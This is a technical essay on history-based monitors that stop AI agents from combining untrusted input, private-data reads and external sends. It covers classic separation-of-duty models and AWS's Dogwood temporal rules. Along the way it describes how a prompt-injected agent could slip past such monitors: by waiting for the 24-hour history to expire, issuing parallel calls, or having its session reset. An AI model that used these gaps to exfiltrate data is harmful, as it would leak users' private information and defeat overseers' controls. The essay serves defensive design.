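Li, Byun and Bertino prefer to apply least privilege more simply, by allowing only one role per session, as Security Enhanced Linux and some other systems already did. If users can activate several roles together, an administrator has to review every possible combination and forbid the bad ones, and 15 roles have more than 32,000 combinations. If a session can have only one role, the administrator reviews 15 roles, and anyone who wants a new combination must create a role for it, where its permissions are visible. Forgetting to define a combination then inconveniences users but doesn't create a security hole.

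This would suit the office agent well. It could have three profiles, {U, S}, {S, X} and {U, X}, and use only one in each session. Its held set would not change during the session, so a check at the start would cover everything it could do. The remaining risk is that text from one session reaches the next.

Kuhn thought activation exclusion could be useful in organisations too small to divide permissions strictly among their staff. He showed that, combined with complete exclusion, it keeps a single session safe, and he suggested auditing afterwards for violations across sessions. After an audit, an organisation may recover money from a dishonest employee, but it can't recover private data that an agent has already sent to an attacker.

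### Prohibiting combinations when credentials are granted

Halil Burak Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies combination rules to permissions instead of roles. The system decides what an agent may have before each task, and it grants a permission only if three components allow it:

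- **A role ceiling** lists everything that agents in a given department may ever have.
- **A classifier**, separate from the agent, reads the user's request and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs.
- **A set of prohibitions** removes a permission if the result would still contain a forbidden combination.

The agent receives credentials only for the capabilities that remain. If it has no credential for sending external email, no injected instruction can make it use one. An attacker who can alter the task description may cause the classifier to make a mistake, but the prohibitions don't depend on that description.

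To test the design, Noyan built a dataset of 600 requests from employees of an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions, then in a separate call labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. An expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. On review, the model was right about as often as the expert. The dataset also revealed gaps in the company's policy. At first, 46 requests needed a permission outside their department's ceiling, and nearly all were plausible work that the policy had overlooked. After Noyan revised the policy and regenerated the data, three requests did.

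The full prohibitions appear in a follow-up by Noyan (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Each one covers a pair of permissions:

| Forbidden pair | Permission removed | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Read the database, make web requests | Make web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Read the database, send external email | Send external email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
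| Read uploaded files, make web requests | Make web requests | None |

These three rules don't make the lethal trifecta structurally impossible, although *Dynamic Capability Scoping* presents them as a way to do so. None of them mentions reading email, so an agent could read the inbox and send external mail, which is the combination in Willison's original example. They also don't mention running code, which could provide all three capabilities if the code has access to private files and the network. A Data and Analytics agent may read the database while it fetches live data from the web, so its exemption allows the whole trifecta.

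The rules are also too strict in places. Forbidding S with X prevents {U, S, X}, but it also blocks an agent that sends figures to an auditor and never reads text from outsiders. Noyan had to exempt Finance for this reason. A rule against all three together would let Finance write to its auditors without an exemption, and would still apply if the Finance agent began reading mail from outsiders.

In Noyan's tests, the prohibitions added nothing when the classifier was working. The ceiling and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the permissions an agent with all 15 would have had, weighted by risk, and left no forbidden pair on any of the 100 test requests. Without the departmental exemptions, seven requests triggered the prohibitions, and in six of them the prohibitions removed a permission the task needed. All the requests were legitimate, so the tests don't show how the prohibitions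 would perform against an attacker who had fooled the classifier.

Noyan also tested what happens if the classifier fails and agents fall back on their department's ceiling:

| Department | Reduction in risk-weighted permissions | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0% |

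The rules block many tasks unnecessarily because a ceiling contains everything a department might need. All departments may read uploaded files, for example, so the third prohibition takes web requests away from all Data and Analytics tasks, even those that involve no uploaded file. Of the 57 tasks the rules blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair.

The version Noyan tested keeps no history. It predicts permissions from the initial request and checks the combination once, on the assumption that the task won't need anything more. But *Dynamic Capability Scoping* acknowledges that real tasks often grow. An agent may start by reading a ticket and then find it needs to inspect and run code. If the system granted new permissions during the task and checked only the new set, it could miss a swap. It could also miss a swap between two tasks that share a context. Noyan suggests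 creating a new agent for each task and shutting it down afterwards, which would prevent swaps between tasks if no memory carried over.

Noyan also describes a version that checks permissions as the agent uses them. The agent could hold both permissions in a forbidden pair, but once it had used one, the monitor would block the other. An agent that never read an uploaded file could make web requests freely, so nearly all of the 57 blocked tasks could go ahead. This version does need a history of which permissions the agent has already used. Noyan recommends it for the prohibitions but has not tested it, since that would require a live agent carrying out tasks step by step.

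## What must a monitor remember about past actions?

To stop an agent from using a forbidden combination, a monitor needs to remember only which capabilities the agent has already used. For the office agent, that means three yes-or-no facts: whether it has read untrusted content (U), whether it has read private data (S), and whether it has sent anything out (X). The monitor can forget how often the agent did each thing, in what order, and with which files.

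Other rules need a more detailed record. To enforce a rule about who may approve an invoice, the monitor must record who has already handled that invoice. To enforce a rule that an edit cancels an earlier approval, it must be able to change the record back to "not approved".

### Four kinds of dynamic separation

Static exclusion needs no memory of past actions, but Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, considered it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in two exclusive roles. They sorted the looser alternatives into four kinds:

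| Kind | What one person may not do | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dynamic | Have two restricted roles active at once | Which roles are active now |
| Object-based | Act on a target they have already acted on | Who has acted on each target |
| Operational | Have roles that together contain every action in a task | Which actions each role contains |
| History-based | Perform every action in a task on the same target | Who did which action to which target |

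The object-based rule stops someone from acting on a document twice, even when company policy allows it. The operational rule stops an employee from ever having permission for all the actions in a task, even if they would use them on different documents. The history-based rule avoids both problems. An employee may create one order and approve another, but may not do both to the same order. The office agent's rule has this form if the whole session counts as a single target.

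Simon and Zurko describe the necessary record as a three-dimensional matrix of bits. The entry for principal *p*, action *a* and target *t* is true if *p* has performed *a* on *t*. Their authorisation toolkit, Adage, has rules that use this history. HasDone allows an action only if some other action has already taken place, so it can require that a cheque be prepared before it is approved and approved before it is issued. NeverDid allows an action only if some other action has never taken place.

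With such rules, Adage can let a user's active roles accumulate until the user logs out. Simon and Zurko argue that this gives the user no extra power, because the history rules limit each action anyway. They still worried about a Trojan horse, a program that secretly acts with its user's authority, which is much the same danger that a hijacked agent poses. Administrators can therefore make Adage ask the user to confirm each use of a powerful role.

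### Why roles alone are not enough

Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) gives the standard example of object-based separation. A purchasing department enters an invoice, verifies it, and authorises payment. Clerks usually enter invoices, but a purchasing officer may help with a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. However, no one verifies an invoice they entered or authorises payment on an invoice they verified.

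Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr argue in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (2003) that the standard role model can't express this rule because it has no record of what anyone has done. Its closest approximation is to forbid users from activating roles that permit two different operations on the same invoice. Nobody could then activate the supervisor role, which permits all three operations.

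Splitting the roles more finely doesn't help while there are fewer roles than permissions. Two invoices and three operations make six permissions, so if a supervisor has five roles to cover them, at least one role must provide two permissions. If both are for the same invoice, the role breaks the rule by itself. If they are for different invoices, the role might permit entering invoice 1 and verifying invoice 2. The supervisor is entitled to enter invoice 1 and authorise invoice 2, but activating the roles for those two steps also lets the supervisor verify invoice 2.

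The assumption that there are fewer roles than permissions is reasonable when administrators write roles by hand. Software that issues credentials to agents could create a separate role for every permission. But it would still have to withdraw the role for authorising invoice 2 once the agent had verified that invoice, which requires a record of the agent's actions.

Mossakowski and colleagues add this record as a predicate, exec(*s*, *op*, *obj*), which is true if session *s* executes operation *op* on object *obj*. The invoice rule then requires that, across all of a user's sessions, exec be true for at most one operation on any invoice.

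### A document that carries its own history

In a paper office, a form carries its history in the signatures on it. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, proposed that database records do the same, using a notation called transaction control expressions. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, give this expression for a purchase order:

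1. requisition • project-leader #x
2. prepare • clerk
3. approve • manager
4. agree • project-leader #x
5. issue • clerk

Each line names a step and the role that may perform it, and the steps must happen in the sequence shown. A different person must perform each step, except that the same person must perform all steps that share a tag, here #x. The project leader who requested the goods therefore has to agree to the final order, and the clerk who prepared the order can't issue it.

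As the work proceeds, the system replaces each role in the expression with the name of the person who performed that step, so the list of constraints gradually becomes a complete history. Suppose Ann requests the goods, Tom prepares the order and Mary approves it. The first three lines are now "requisition • Ann", "prepare • Tom" and "approve • Mary". Only Ann can perform the fourth step, and any clerk except Tom can perform the fifth.

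To enforce the last step, the system has to check that the clerk did *not* prepare the order. Ammann and Sandhu point out that most earlier access-control models couldn't do this, because they granted access when a right was present and couldn't test for its absence. But if a model allows such tests everywhere, working out whether a user could ever obtain a given right becomes NP-hard. Ammann and Sandhu therefore allow the tests only in rules that a program generates from these expressions.

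The notation suits documents that go through a few steps and then leave the system. A bank account may have hundreds of debits and credits, so Sandhu proposes keeping only a short history for it, such as who opened it and who closed it. Clerks change the balance only by processing a voucher, which carries its own full history.

Sandhu, and Nash and Poland, also let one person take responsibility for a step that another has done. If a supervisor prepares a voucher while the clerks are at lunch, a clerk can later take responsibility for that step, which leaves the supervisor free to approve the voucher. This works for responsibility but wouldn't work for information, because putting another agent's name in the record doesn't remove a contract from the context window of the agent that read it.

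### The Chinese Wall

When a rule restricts access to information, the monitor must record what each reader has already read. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash modelled a rule that bars financial analysts from advising a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. The model groups files into company datasets, and the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may read about at most one company in each class, but may choose which.

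The system keeps a matrix *N* with a row for each user and a column for each file. The entry *N*(*u*, *c*) is true if user *u* has ever had access to file *c*, and every entry starts as false. Let *x* be a file's conflict class and *y* its company dataset. The system lets user *u* read file *r* if and only if, for every file *c* where *N*(*u*, *c*) is true:

*x*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>r</sub> or *y*<sub>c</sub> = *y*<sub>r</sub>

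A user may open a file only if every file they have already seen either belongs to a different class or concerns the same company. An analyst who has read about Oil Company A may then read about Bank A, but not Oil Company B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would deny access to Oil Company A instead. A companion rule restricts writing so that analysts cannot pass information to one another through shared files.

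Brewer and Nash compared this with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives each user a fixed clearance. Suppose there are nine companies in three conflict classes: {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} and {3, 6, 9}. An administrator could give each analyst one company from each class, which allows 27 combinations. User A gets {1, 2, 3} and User B gets {4, 8, 6}.

User B then falls ill, and management wants User A to cover company 8. Changing User A's clearance to {1, 8, 3} is one of the 27 permitted choices, but it is safe only if User A hasn't read the files of company 2, which competes with company 8. If User A has read them, the change gives one person access to both competitors' secrets. The administrator can't tell from the clearances whether User A has read the files, because clearances record only what User A was allowed to read.

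This is the same kind of swap that let Bob pay for his own order, and the administrator needs a record of past access to tell whether it is safe. An agent platform that reassigns permissions during a task needs the same kind of record.

### The basic monitor

The Chinese Wall forbids pairs of datasets. The same idea works for forbidden combinations of any size. Let *H* be the agent's used set, and let *R* be the set of capabilities that a request would exercise. *R* often has just one member, but a request to read the inbox has *R* = {U, S}. The monitor works as follows:

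1. Start with *H* empty.
2. When a request arrives, deny it if *H* ∪ *R* contains a forbidden combination.
3. Otherwise allow it, and replace *H* with *H* ∪ *R*.

If every action goes through this monitor, *H* includes everything the agent has used. The agent therefore never uses a whole forbidden combination, because *H* never contains one. The proof is by induction. *H* starts empty, so it contains no forbidden combination. If it contains none when a request arrives, it still contains none afterwards, because a denied request leaves *H* unchanged and an allowed request changes it to *H* ∪ *R*, which has just passed the check.

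The monitor also denies only requests that would break this rule. When it denies a request, *H* ∪ *R* contains some forbidden combination *F*, so the agent would have used all of *F* if the request had gone ahead. Any monitor that enforces the rule would have to deny the same request at that point.

Besides complete mediation, the proof requires the monitor to know which capabilities each request actually exercises, which was the problem with Claude's web-reading tool, and to check each request and update *H* in one indivisible step. Otherwise, an agent that has used U could request S and X at the same time. Each request would pass a check against {U}, and together they would complete the forbidden combination.

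For the office agent, a run through U, S and X looks like this:

| Request | Used set before | Decision | Used set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | {} | Allow | {U} |
| S | {U} | Allow | {U, S} |
| X | {U, S} | Deny | {U, S} |

The agent can keep reading web pages and contracts, but it can't send anything. Changes to its permissions make no difference, because the used set never shrinks. The basic monitor would therefore have denied the message to the supplier, which every per-step check allowed.

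An agent may also hold all three capabilities from the start, as long as it doesn't use them all. Noyan's check at the time of use, which is untested, is this same monitor applied to forbidden pairs of capabilities.

### Denying only the send

The basic monitor denies whichever of the three capabilities comes last, but only a send that follows both U and S is dangerous. A looser monitor can therefore allow all reads and deny a request only if it includes X and *H* ∪ *R* contains both U and S.

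| Order of requests | Basic monitor | Looser monitor |
|---|---|---|
| U, S, X | Denies X | Denies X |
| S, U, X | Denies X | Denies X |
| U, X, S | Denies S | Allows all |
| S, X, U | Denies U | Allows all |
| X, U, S | Denies S | Allows all |
| X, S, U | Denies U | Allows all |

In the last four orders, the agent uses all three capabilities, and the monitor then denies any further sends. The looser monitor needs to store less than the basic one. It does not need to record past sends, because under this rule a send never makes a later action more dangerous. Two bits are enough, one for U and one for S.

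The looser monitor stops the theft only if its record matches what is in the context window. If the user's first prompt contains private data, the monitor should start with S already in the used set.

Both monitors ignore targets, so they block some harmless messages. Suppose the only private file the agent has opened is its firm's contract with a supplier, and it now tries to write to that supplier. The supplier already has the contract, so the message can't reveal it to anyone new. A monitor with Simon and Zurko's full matrix could allow the message, but someone would have to write the rule and keep track of what each outsider already knows.

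### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Researchers worked on similar monitors in the late 1990s because web browsers had begun to download and run programs from strangers. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes one for Java called Deeds. One of its policies, "one-out-of-*k*", sorts each program into one of several classes by what it does. In the paper's example, the classes are browsers, which may connect to remote sites, editors, which may modify files they have created, and shells, which may start other programs. Once a program has behaved like one of these, Deeds denies it the privileges of the others.

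This is stricter than the office agent's rule, which allows any two capabilities out of three. One-out-of-*k* allows only one class out of *k*, so it forbids every pair of classes.

Searching a full log at each request would have been too slow for Deeds, because typical Java programs crossed between protection domains about 30,000 times per second of processor time. Edjlali and colleagues noticed that many policies need only a short summary of past actions. For example, a monitor can stop a program from both reading local files and opening network connections by storing two bits, which record whether the program has ever opened a file and whether it has ever opened a connection.

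Agents make far fewer requests, so speed matters less for them. A full log is also useful alongside the summary, because an administrator may add a rule during a task. If the monitor stored only what the old rules needed, its records may not show whether the agent has already done part of what the new rule forbids.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what any monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program before it takes a forbidden one. It can't see the future, or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

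- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that these include history-based access-control policies, which both of the office agent's monitors enforce. A ban on all information flow fails the first condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Pandey and colleagues' scheduling assistant leaked information in this way.

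Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has states, one or more of them starting states, and rules for moving between states when the program takes a step. If no rule covers a step, the automaton rejects it. His main example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton for this policy has one state for "no file read" and another for "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no rule for sending.

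The basic monitor for the office agent is an automaton with seven states, one for each subset of {U, S, X} except the full set. The looser monitor has four, one for each subset of {U, S}.

An automaton's definition of each step must cover every way the target can perform it. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The target also must not be able to alter the automaton's state. For an agent, this means that the used set can't be kept as a note in the context window or in a file that the agent can edit.

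### Storing what is still allowed

A system could record what a program may still do instead of what it has done. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposed this for platforms such as Java, where trusted and untrusted code call each other. Java determined what a piece of code could do by inspecting the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. Suppose trusted function A calls untrusted function B, B finishes, and A then calls C to delete a file. B is no longer on the stack, so the inspection misses it, even though B may have determined which file C deletes.

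A per-step limit on an agent ignores a hostile page read earlier in much the same way.

Abadi and Fournet give each piece of code a fixed set of static rights, based on where it came from. The system also keeps a set of current rights, *D*. Whenever a piece of code with static rights *S*(*code*) runs, the system updates *D*:

*D* ← *D* ∩ *S*(*code*)

If B has no right to delete files, that right disappears from *D* when B runs, and C can't delete anything. Code that needs a lost right can explicitly restore it, but only if its own static rights include it. An agent's model shouldn't have this power, because a hostile page could cause it to restore the right to send. A person or software outside the model would have to make that decision. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann accept that the history-based approach is safe but object that it may stop authorised code from running.

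Intersection can't express the office agent's rule with these three capabilities. The agent should keep X after using U alone, so the set of rights that remains after U must include X. It should also keep X after using S alone, so the set that remains after S must include X too. The intersection of the two sets then includes X, so the agent can still send after using both U and S. Removing X from either set would prevent this, but would also forbid a pair of capabilities that the rule allows.

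Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, found the same difficulty with blacklists. If a user may not use both *p*₁ and *p*₂, the system can put *p*₂ on the user's blacklist as soon as they use *p*₁. If the forbidden combination is {*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃}, it isn't clear what to blacklist after *p*₁. Blacklisting both *p*₂ and *p*₃ is too strict, but if the system blacklists neither, it has no record that the user has used *p*₁.

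Crampton limited his method to pairs, but suggested an extension that stores the part of the combination the user hasn't used yet. For the office agent, this unused set would start as {U, S, X}, then become {S, X} after U and {X} after S. The monitor would then deny X. The unused set holds the same information as the used set. Crampton avoided full histories because he expected them to be too slow for large organisations, but the used set of one agent takes only three bits.

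### When a set is not enough

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies records like the used set, called shallow histories, which keep the set of past events but not their order. For a rule to work with a shallow history, it must allow the same next steps after any two histories that contain the same events. Both of the office agent's monitors meet this condition because their decisions depend only on *H* and the new request.

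A shallow history can even enforce some rules about order. To require preparation before approval, the monitor checks whether "prepare" is in the set of past actions when someone asks to approve, and denies the request if it isn't. It doesn't need to store the order of those actions, because it checks each request as it arrives.

Problems start when a later event cancels an earlier one. Suppose the office agent drafts a message, a person approves it, and the agent may send it only if the approval came after the latest edit. Compare two histories:

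- Edit, approve. The agent may send the message.
- Edit, approve, edit. The agent may not send it, because nobody has approved the new text.

Both histories contain the same set of events, {edit, approve}. A monitor with a shallow history must treat them the same way, so it will make the wrong decision in one of them. If it allows both, a hijacked agent can get approval for a harmless draft and then add private data before sending it.

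The monitor can fix this by storing one extra bit for each draft instead of the whole sequence. An approval turns the bit on, and an edit turns it off. Nash and Poland had a similar solution for invoices. Each invoice has a label with a space for the name of the person who performed each step. If someone changes the data in a way that invalidates earlier steps, the system replaces the names for those steps with "not yet executed", and people have to do them again.

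The events can also be made more specific. If each edit creates a numbered version, the monitor can record "approve version 3" and allow the agent to send version 3 but not version 4. A set is then enough again, although it grows with every approval.

Crampton left order out of his rules because he expected business software to impose it. A financial application, for example, is unlikely to let anyone issue a cheque that doesn't exist yet. This assumption is weaker for agents because a language model usually chooses the order of its own tool calls, so the monitor has to enforce order where it matters.

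Mossakowski and colleagues use temporal logic to add the order of actions to their role model. This logic has operators such as "at some earlier step". In their version of the invoice example, a user may verify an invoice only if someone has already entered it, and may authorise payment only if someone has already verified it. With a "since" operator, the same kind of logic could require that nobody has edited a draft since a person approved it.

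Their temporal rules also cover what a user is authorised to do, not just what the user does. The software could therefore remove the sending tool from the office agent's list as soon as the agent had used both U and S, without waiting for it to try to send something.

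## How do history rules work in a deployed agent product?

Amazon Web Services began offering temporal rules for AI agents in August 2026. One short rule can stop the office agent from sending anything once the agent has read both untrusted content and private data, even if its permissions changed in between. But the rule covers only the last 24 hours, and if an administrator changes the temporal rules, the agent must start a new session with an empty history.

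In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, an agent's tool calls go through a gateway, where a policy engine allows or denies each one. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the agent never sees the rules and can't alter the stored history. The engine checks only what goes through the gateway, so it would miss a file that the agent uploaded from a shell on its own machine. AWS has since released Strands Box, which applies the same rule language to sandboxes for agents.

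### From Cedar to Dogwood

AgentCore first used Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. It is stateless, so its decisions don't depend on what the agent did earlier, and by itself it can enforce only per-step limits.

Dogwood, the newer language, accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions on past events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's interpreter first checks the condition against the history, then passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the current request. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

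AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators:

| Operator | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | Whether a matching event happened in the window | The agent verified the customer's identity in the last 15 minutes |
| `since within` | Whether a condition has held ever since a matching event in the window | Nobody has edited the draft since a person approved it |
| `count` | How many matching events happened | No more than three refunds in an hour |
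| `sum` | The total of some field across matching events | No more than $50,000 transferred in 12 hours |

The history contains three kinds of event, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines as follows:

- **Request:** the engine authorised a call. The event includes the call's inputs.
- **Response:** the tool returned successfully. The event includes the inputs and outputs.
- **Error:** the engine denied the call, or the tool failed. The event includes the inputs.

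AWS is inconsistent about denied calls. Under these definitions they count only as errors, but AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts them as requests too. If denied calls counted as requests, a rule against a forbidden combination could stop an agent from sending even though its request for a contract was denied.

### The office agent's rule

Suppose the office agent has one tool for each capability: `read_web` for U, `read_contract` for S and `send_mail` for X. This rule forbids X after both U and S:

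```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_mail",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        AgentCore::Action::"Office___read_web"::request{
            eventResource: resource }
    &&
    formerly within 24h
        AgentCore::Action::"Office___read_contract"::request{
            eventResource: resource }
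};
```

Each part does a separate job:

- `forbid` makes the engine deny the call even if another rule permits it.
- `principal` has no condition attached, so the rule applies to every caller.
- `action` limits the rule to the sending tool, and `resource` limits it to one gateway. A real rule would give the gateway's full identifier.
- `when temporal` introduces the conditions on the history.
- The first `formerly within 24h` is true if the engine authorised a web request in the last 24 hours. The second is the same for contracts.
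- `eventResource: resource` restricts each match to events on the same gateway. AWS requires it in every condition of this kind.
- `&&` means that both conditions must be true, but the two reads can come in either order.

The engine denies everything by default, so the administrator also needs ordinary permit rules for the three tools.

This is the looser of the two monitors described earlier. The basic monitor denies whichever capability would complete the set, so it needs three forbid rules, one for each capability.

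AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a similar rule for a healthcare agent. Once the agent has read a patient's chart, it can't call any external service for the rest of the session. The rule applies whether or not the agent has read untrusted content, so it also blocks some messages that the office agent's rule would allow.

### Calls that run in parallel

Whether a rule matches requests or responses matters most when an agent makes several calls at once. In an AWS example that InfoQ retells, a rule caps transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished:

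| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision using responses | Total of requests, including this one | Decision using requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The version that uses responses lets $6,000 through. Adding the current transfer to the total wouldn't help, because each transfer would bring the total to only $2,000.

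An agent under the basic monitor can complete a forbidden combination in the same way, by requesting S and X together after it has used U. If the three forbid rules match responses, the engine allows both calls because neither has a response yet. If the rules match requests, the engine denies whichever call it considers second. Matching requests works only if the engine handles the calls one after the other, which it does because AWS limits each session to one authorisation request at a time.

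The looser rule is less vulnerable to this, because a model that writes both calls in one turn hasn't seen the contract when it writes the message. Even so, the looser rule should match requests rather than responses. AWS notes that the engine records a response shortly after the call completes, so a fast agent might have the contract in its context before the read appears in the history. A failed call can also bring in hostile text, such as a web server's error page, and the engine would record an error instead of a response. However, matching requests means that a failed attempt to open a contract counts as reading one.

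Matching requests doesn't fix every rule. One of AWS's examples makes an approval valid for a single transfer by permitting a transfer only if none has completed since the latest approval. Two simultaneous transfers could both pass on one approval. If the rule matched requests instead, it would block every transfer, because the history already includes the request being checked. With a rule like this, the application has to hold back the second transfer until the first finishes.

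### How much one rule can cover

As of September 2026, AWS allows 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy, and a window of at most 24 hours for each condition.

A forbid rule for a combination of *m* capabilities needs *m* − 1 `formerly` operators, because the current request supplies the last capability. With three operators, one rule can therefore cover up to four capabilities. The office agent's rule uses two operators, which leaves one for an exception.

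An administrator might use the third operator to let the agent write to a supplier once it has opened a contract with that supplier, since the supplier already has that contract. But the exception would still apply if the agent had also opened a competitor's contract, which it could then send to the supplier. A safe exception would have to require that every contract in the history belongs to the recipient.

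Permit rules can cover larger combinations. Suppose the agent may use X until it has used all of A, B, C and D. The administrator writes four permit rules for X, each with a single operator. The first applies unless the agent has used A, the second unless it has used B, and so on. The engine needs only one permit, so it allows X until the agent has used all four. This method is more fragile than a forbid rule, because anyone who later adds an unconditional permit rule for X removes the restriction.

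The number of tools can be more limiting than the number of capabilities. In AWS's documented examples, each condition on the history names a single tool. If five tools provide U and five provide S, a separate forbid rule for each pair uses all 25 policies. Extra sending tools don't require more rules, because one rule can list several actions. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists much higher limits of 1,000 policies of all kinds per engine and, by default, 100 targets per gateway with 1,000 tools each. An administrator could reduce the number of rules by putting all web reading behind one tool.

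### What the engine forgets after a day

AWS deletes events that are more than 24 hours old. A session expires only after 24 hours without activity, so an agent that keeps working can keep its session open for longer than AWS stores its events.

Suppose the office agent reads a supplier's web page and a contract at 9:00 on Monday. By 9:01 on Tuesday, neither read is in the history, so the engine allows the agent to send, though both texts may still be in its context window. The engine would allow the send even if only one read had expired, because the rule blocks sending only when both are in the history. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that instructs the agent to wait a day before sending.

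AgentCore's own hosting service reduces this risk because it ends an agent's session after eight hours by default. The conversation ends with the session unless the application saves and reloads it. Customers who run their agents elsewhere and use only the gateway would need to clear the context, and any notes the agent has copied from it, before the oldest read expires.

### Changing the rules during a session

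If an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS invalidates every active session on the policy's engine. The agent's next request fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS does this because the old history no longer matches the current rules.

Starting a new policy session when a rule changes can remove protection during a task. Suppose the office agent has read a web page and a contract, so it can't send. An administrator then tightens the policy by adding an unrelated limit on refunds. The application starts a new session, which erases the record of what the agent read but keeps the conversation. The agent can now send the contract to anyone. The application should therefore clear the context whenever it starts a new policy session. This applies even when no rule has changed, because the caller chooses the session's identifier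 and can start a new session at any time.

Administrators can avoid most of these resets by treating temporary permissions as events. Suppose the user wants to grant S for ten minutes. The administrator writes a rule in advance that permits `read_contract` if an approval tool returned "approved" within the last ten minutes. The permission starts and ends without a rule change, so the history does not reset. Only a person should be able to give the approval, and no other rule may permit `read_contract`.

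### Losing Cedar's automated analysis

AWS chose Cedar for AgentCore partly because software can analyse its rules mathematically. For example, a tool can check whether an edited policy allows any request that the old one denied, without trying the requests one by one. These tools don't support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Temporal rules also need stored events, and the rules can take longer to check as the history grows.

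The loss matters because temporal rules are easy to get wrong, as AWS's own examples for a private banking agent show. One rule is meant to stop trades after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. As printed, it does the opposite and allows trades only when the adviser has not been in contact within the last 15 minutes.

The trade limits in the same example also fail when combined. AWS writes them as separate permit rules, including a $60,000 cap on total trades and a rule that requires approval for trades of $25,000 or more. A single permit is enough to allow a trade, so the approval rule lets a $20,000 trade through even if the session has already reached the cap. Forbid rules would have avoided this, and AWS uses them for caps elsewhere in its documentation.

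AWS also offers a tool that translates written policies into Dogwood. It checks that each rule is well formed and uses real tool names, but AWS warns that a person still has to check that the rule means what its author intended. Administrators can run a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. The office agent's rule is simple enough to test by hand on the six orders of U, S and X, but a set of 25 interacting rules would be much harder.

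NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, has prioritized policy analysis. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives "decidable policy comparison" as a reason for adopting Cedar, meaning that a program can always work out how two policies differ, and presents temporal policies as a later step.

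## What happens when a permission is withdrawn but its data remains?

Withdrawing permission to read private data stops an agent from reading more of it, but doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Suppose the user grants the office agent S (read private data) for ten minutes. The agent opens a contract, saves a summary in notes.txt, and stores the main terms in its long-term memory. When S expires, information from the contract remains in the agent's context window, notes.txt and long-term memory.

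A monitor with a used set records that the agent exercised S, but it attaches that record to the session, not the data, so the used set starts empty in a new session. If the agent then opens notes.txt, the monitor doesn't count this as S, because the file is outside the contracts folder. The agent can then read a web page and send a message. Its used set is {U, X}, which is allowed, but its context window contained both private data and a stranger's text when it sent the message.

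To catch this, the system has to attach a record to the data itself. The record is usually a label on a file or on an agent's context that shows how sensitive or untrusted the data's sources are. When the data moves, the label moves with it.

### The Chinese Wall's write rule

Brewer and Nash faced the same problem in their Chinese Wall policy, whose read rule lets an analyst see the files of only one company in each group of competitors. The rule allows User A to read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and User B to read about Oil Company B and Bank A. But if User A copies something from Oil Company A's files into a Bank A file, User B can read it there and learn about two competing oil companies.

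Their write rule prevents this. A user may write to a file only if the read rule gives them access to it and they can't read any other company's confidential files. In the formal version, let *y* be a file's company dataset and *y*₀ a special dataset for sanitized information, which is data that someone has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. User *u* may write to file *b* only if, for every file *a* that *u* has accessed:

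*y*<sub>a</sub> = *y*<sub>b</sub> or *y*<sub>a</sub> = *y*₀

Under Brewer and Nash's rule, a user who has read Oil Company A's files can't write to Bank A's. Brewer and Nash proved that, under this rule, confidential information never leaves its own company's dataset. Passing it through more users doesn't change this, because each write either stays within one company's dataset or carries only sanitized information.

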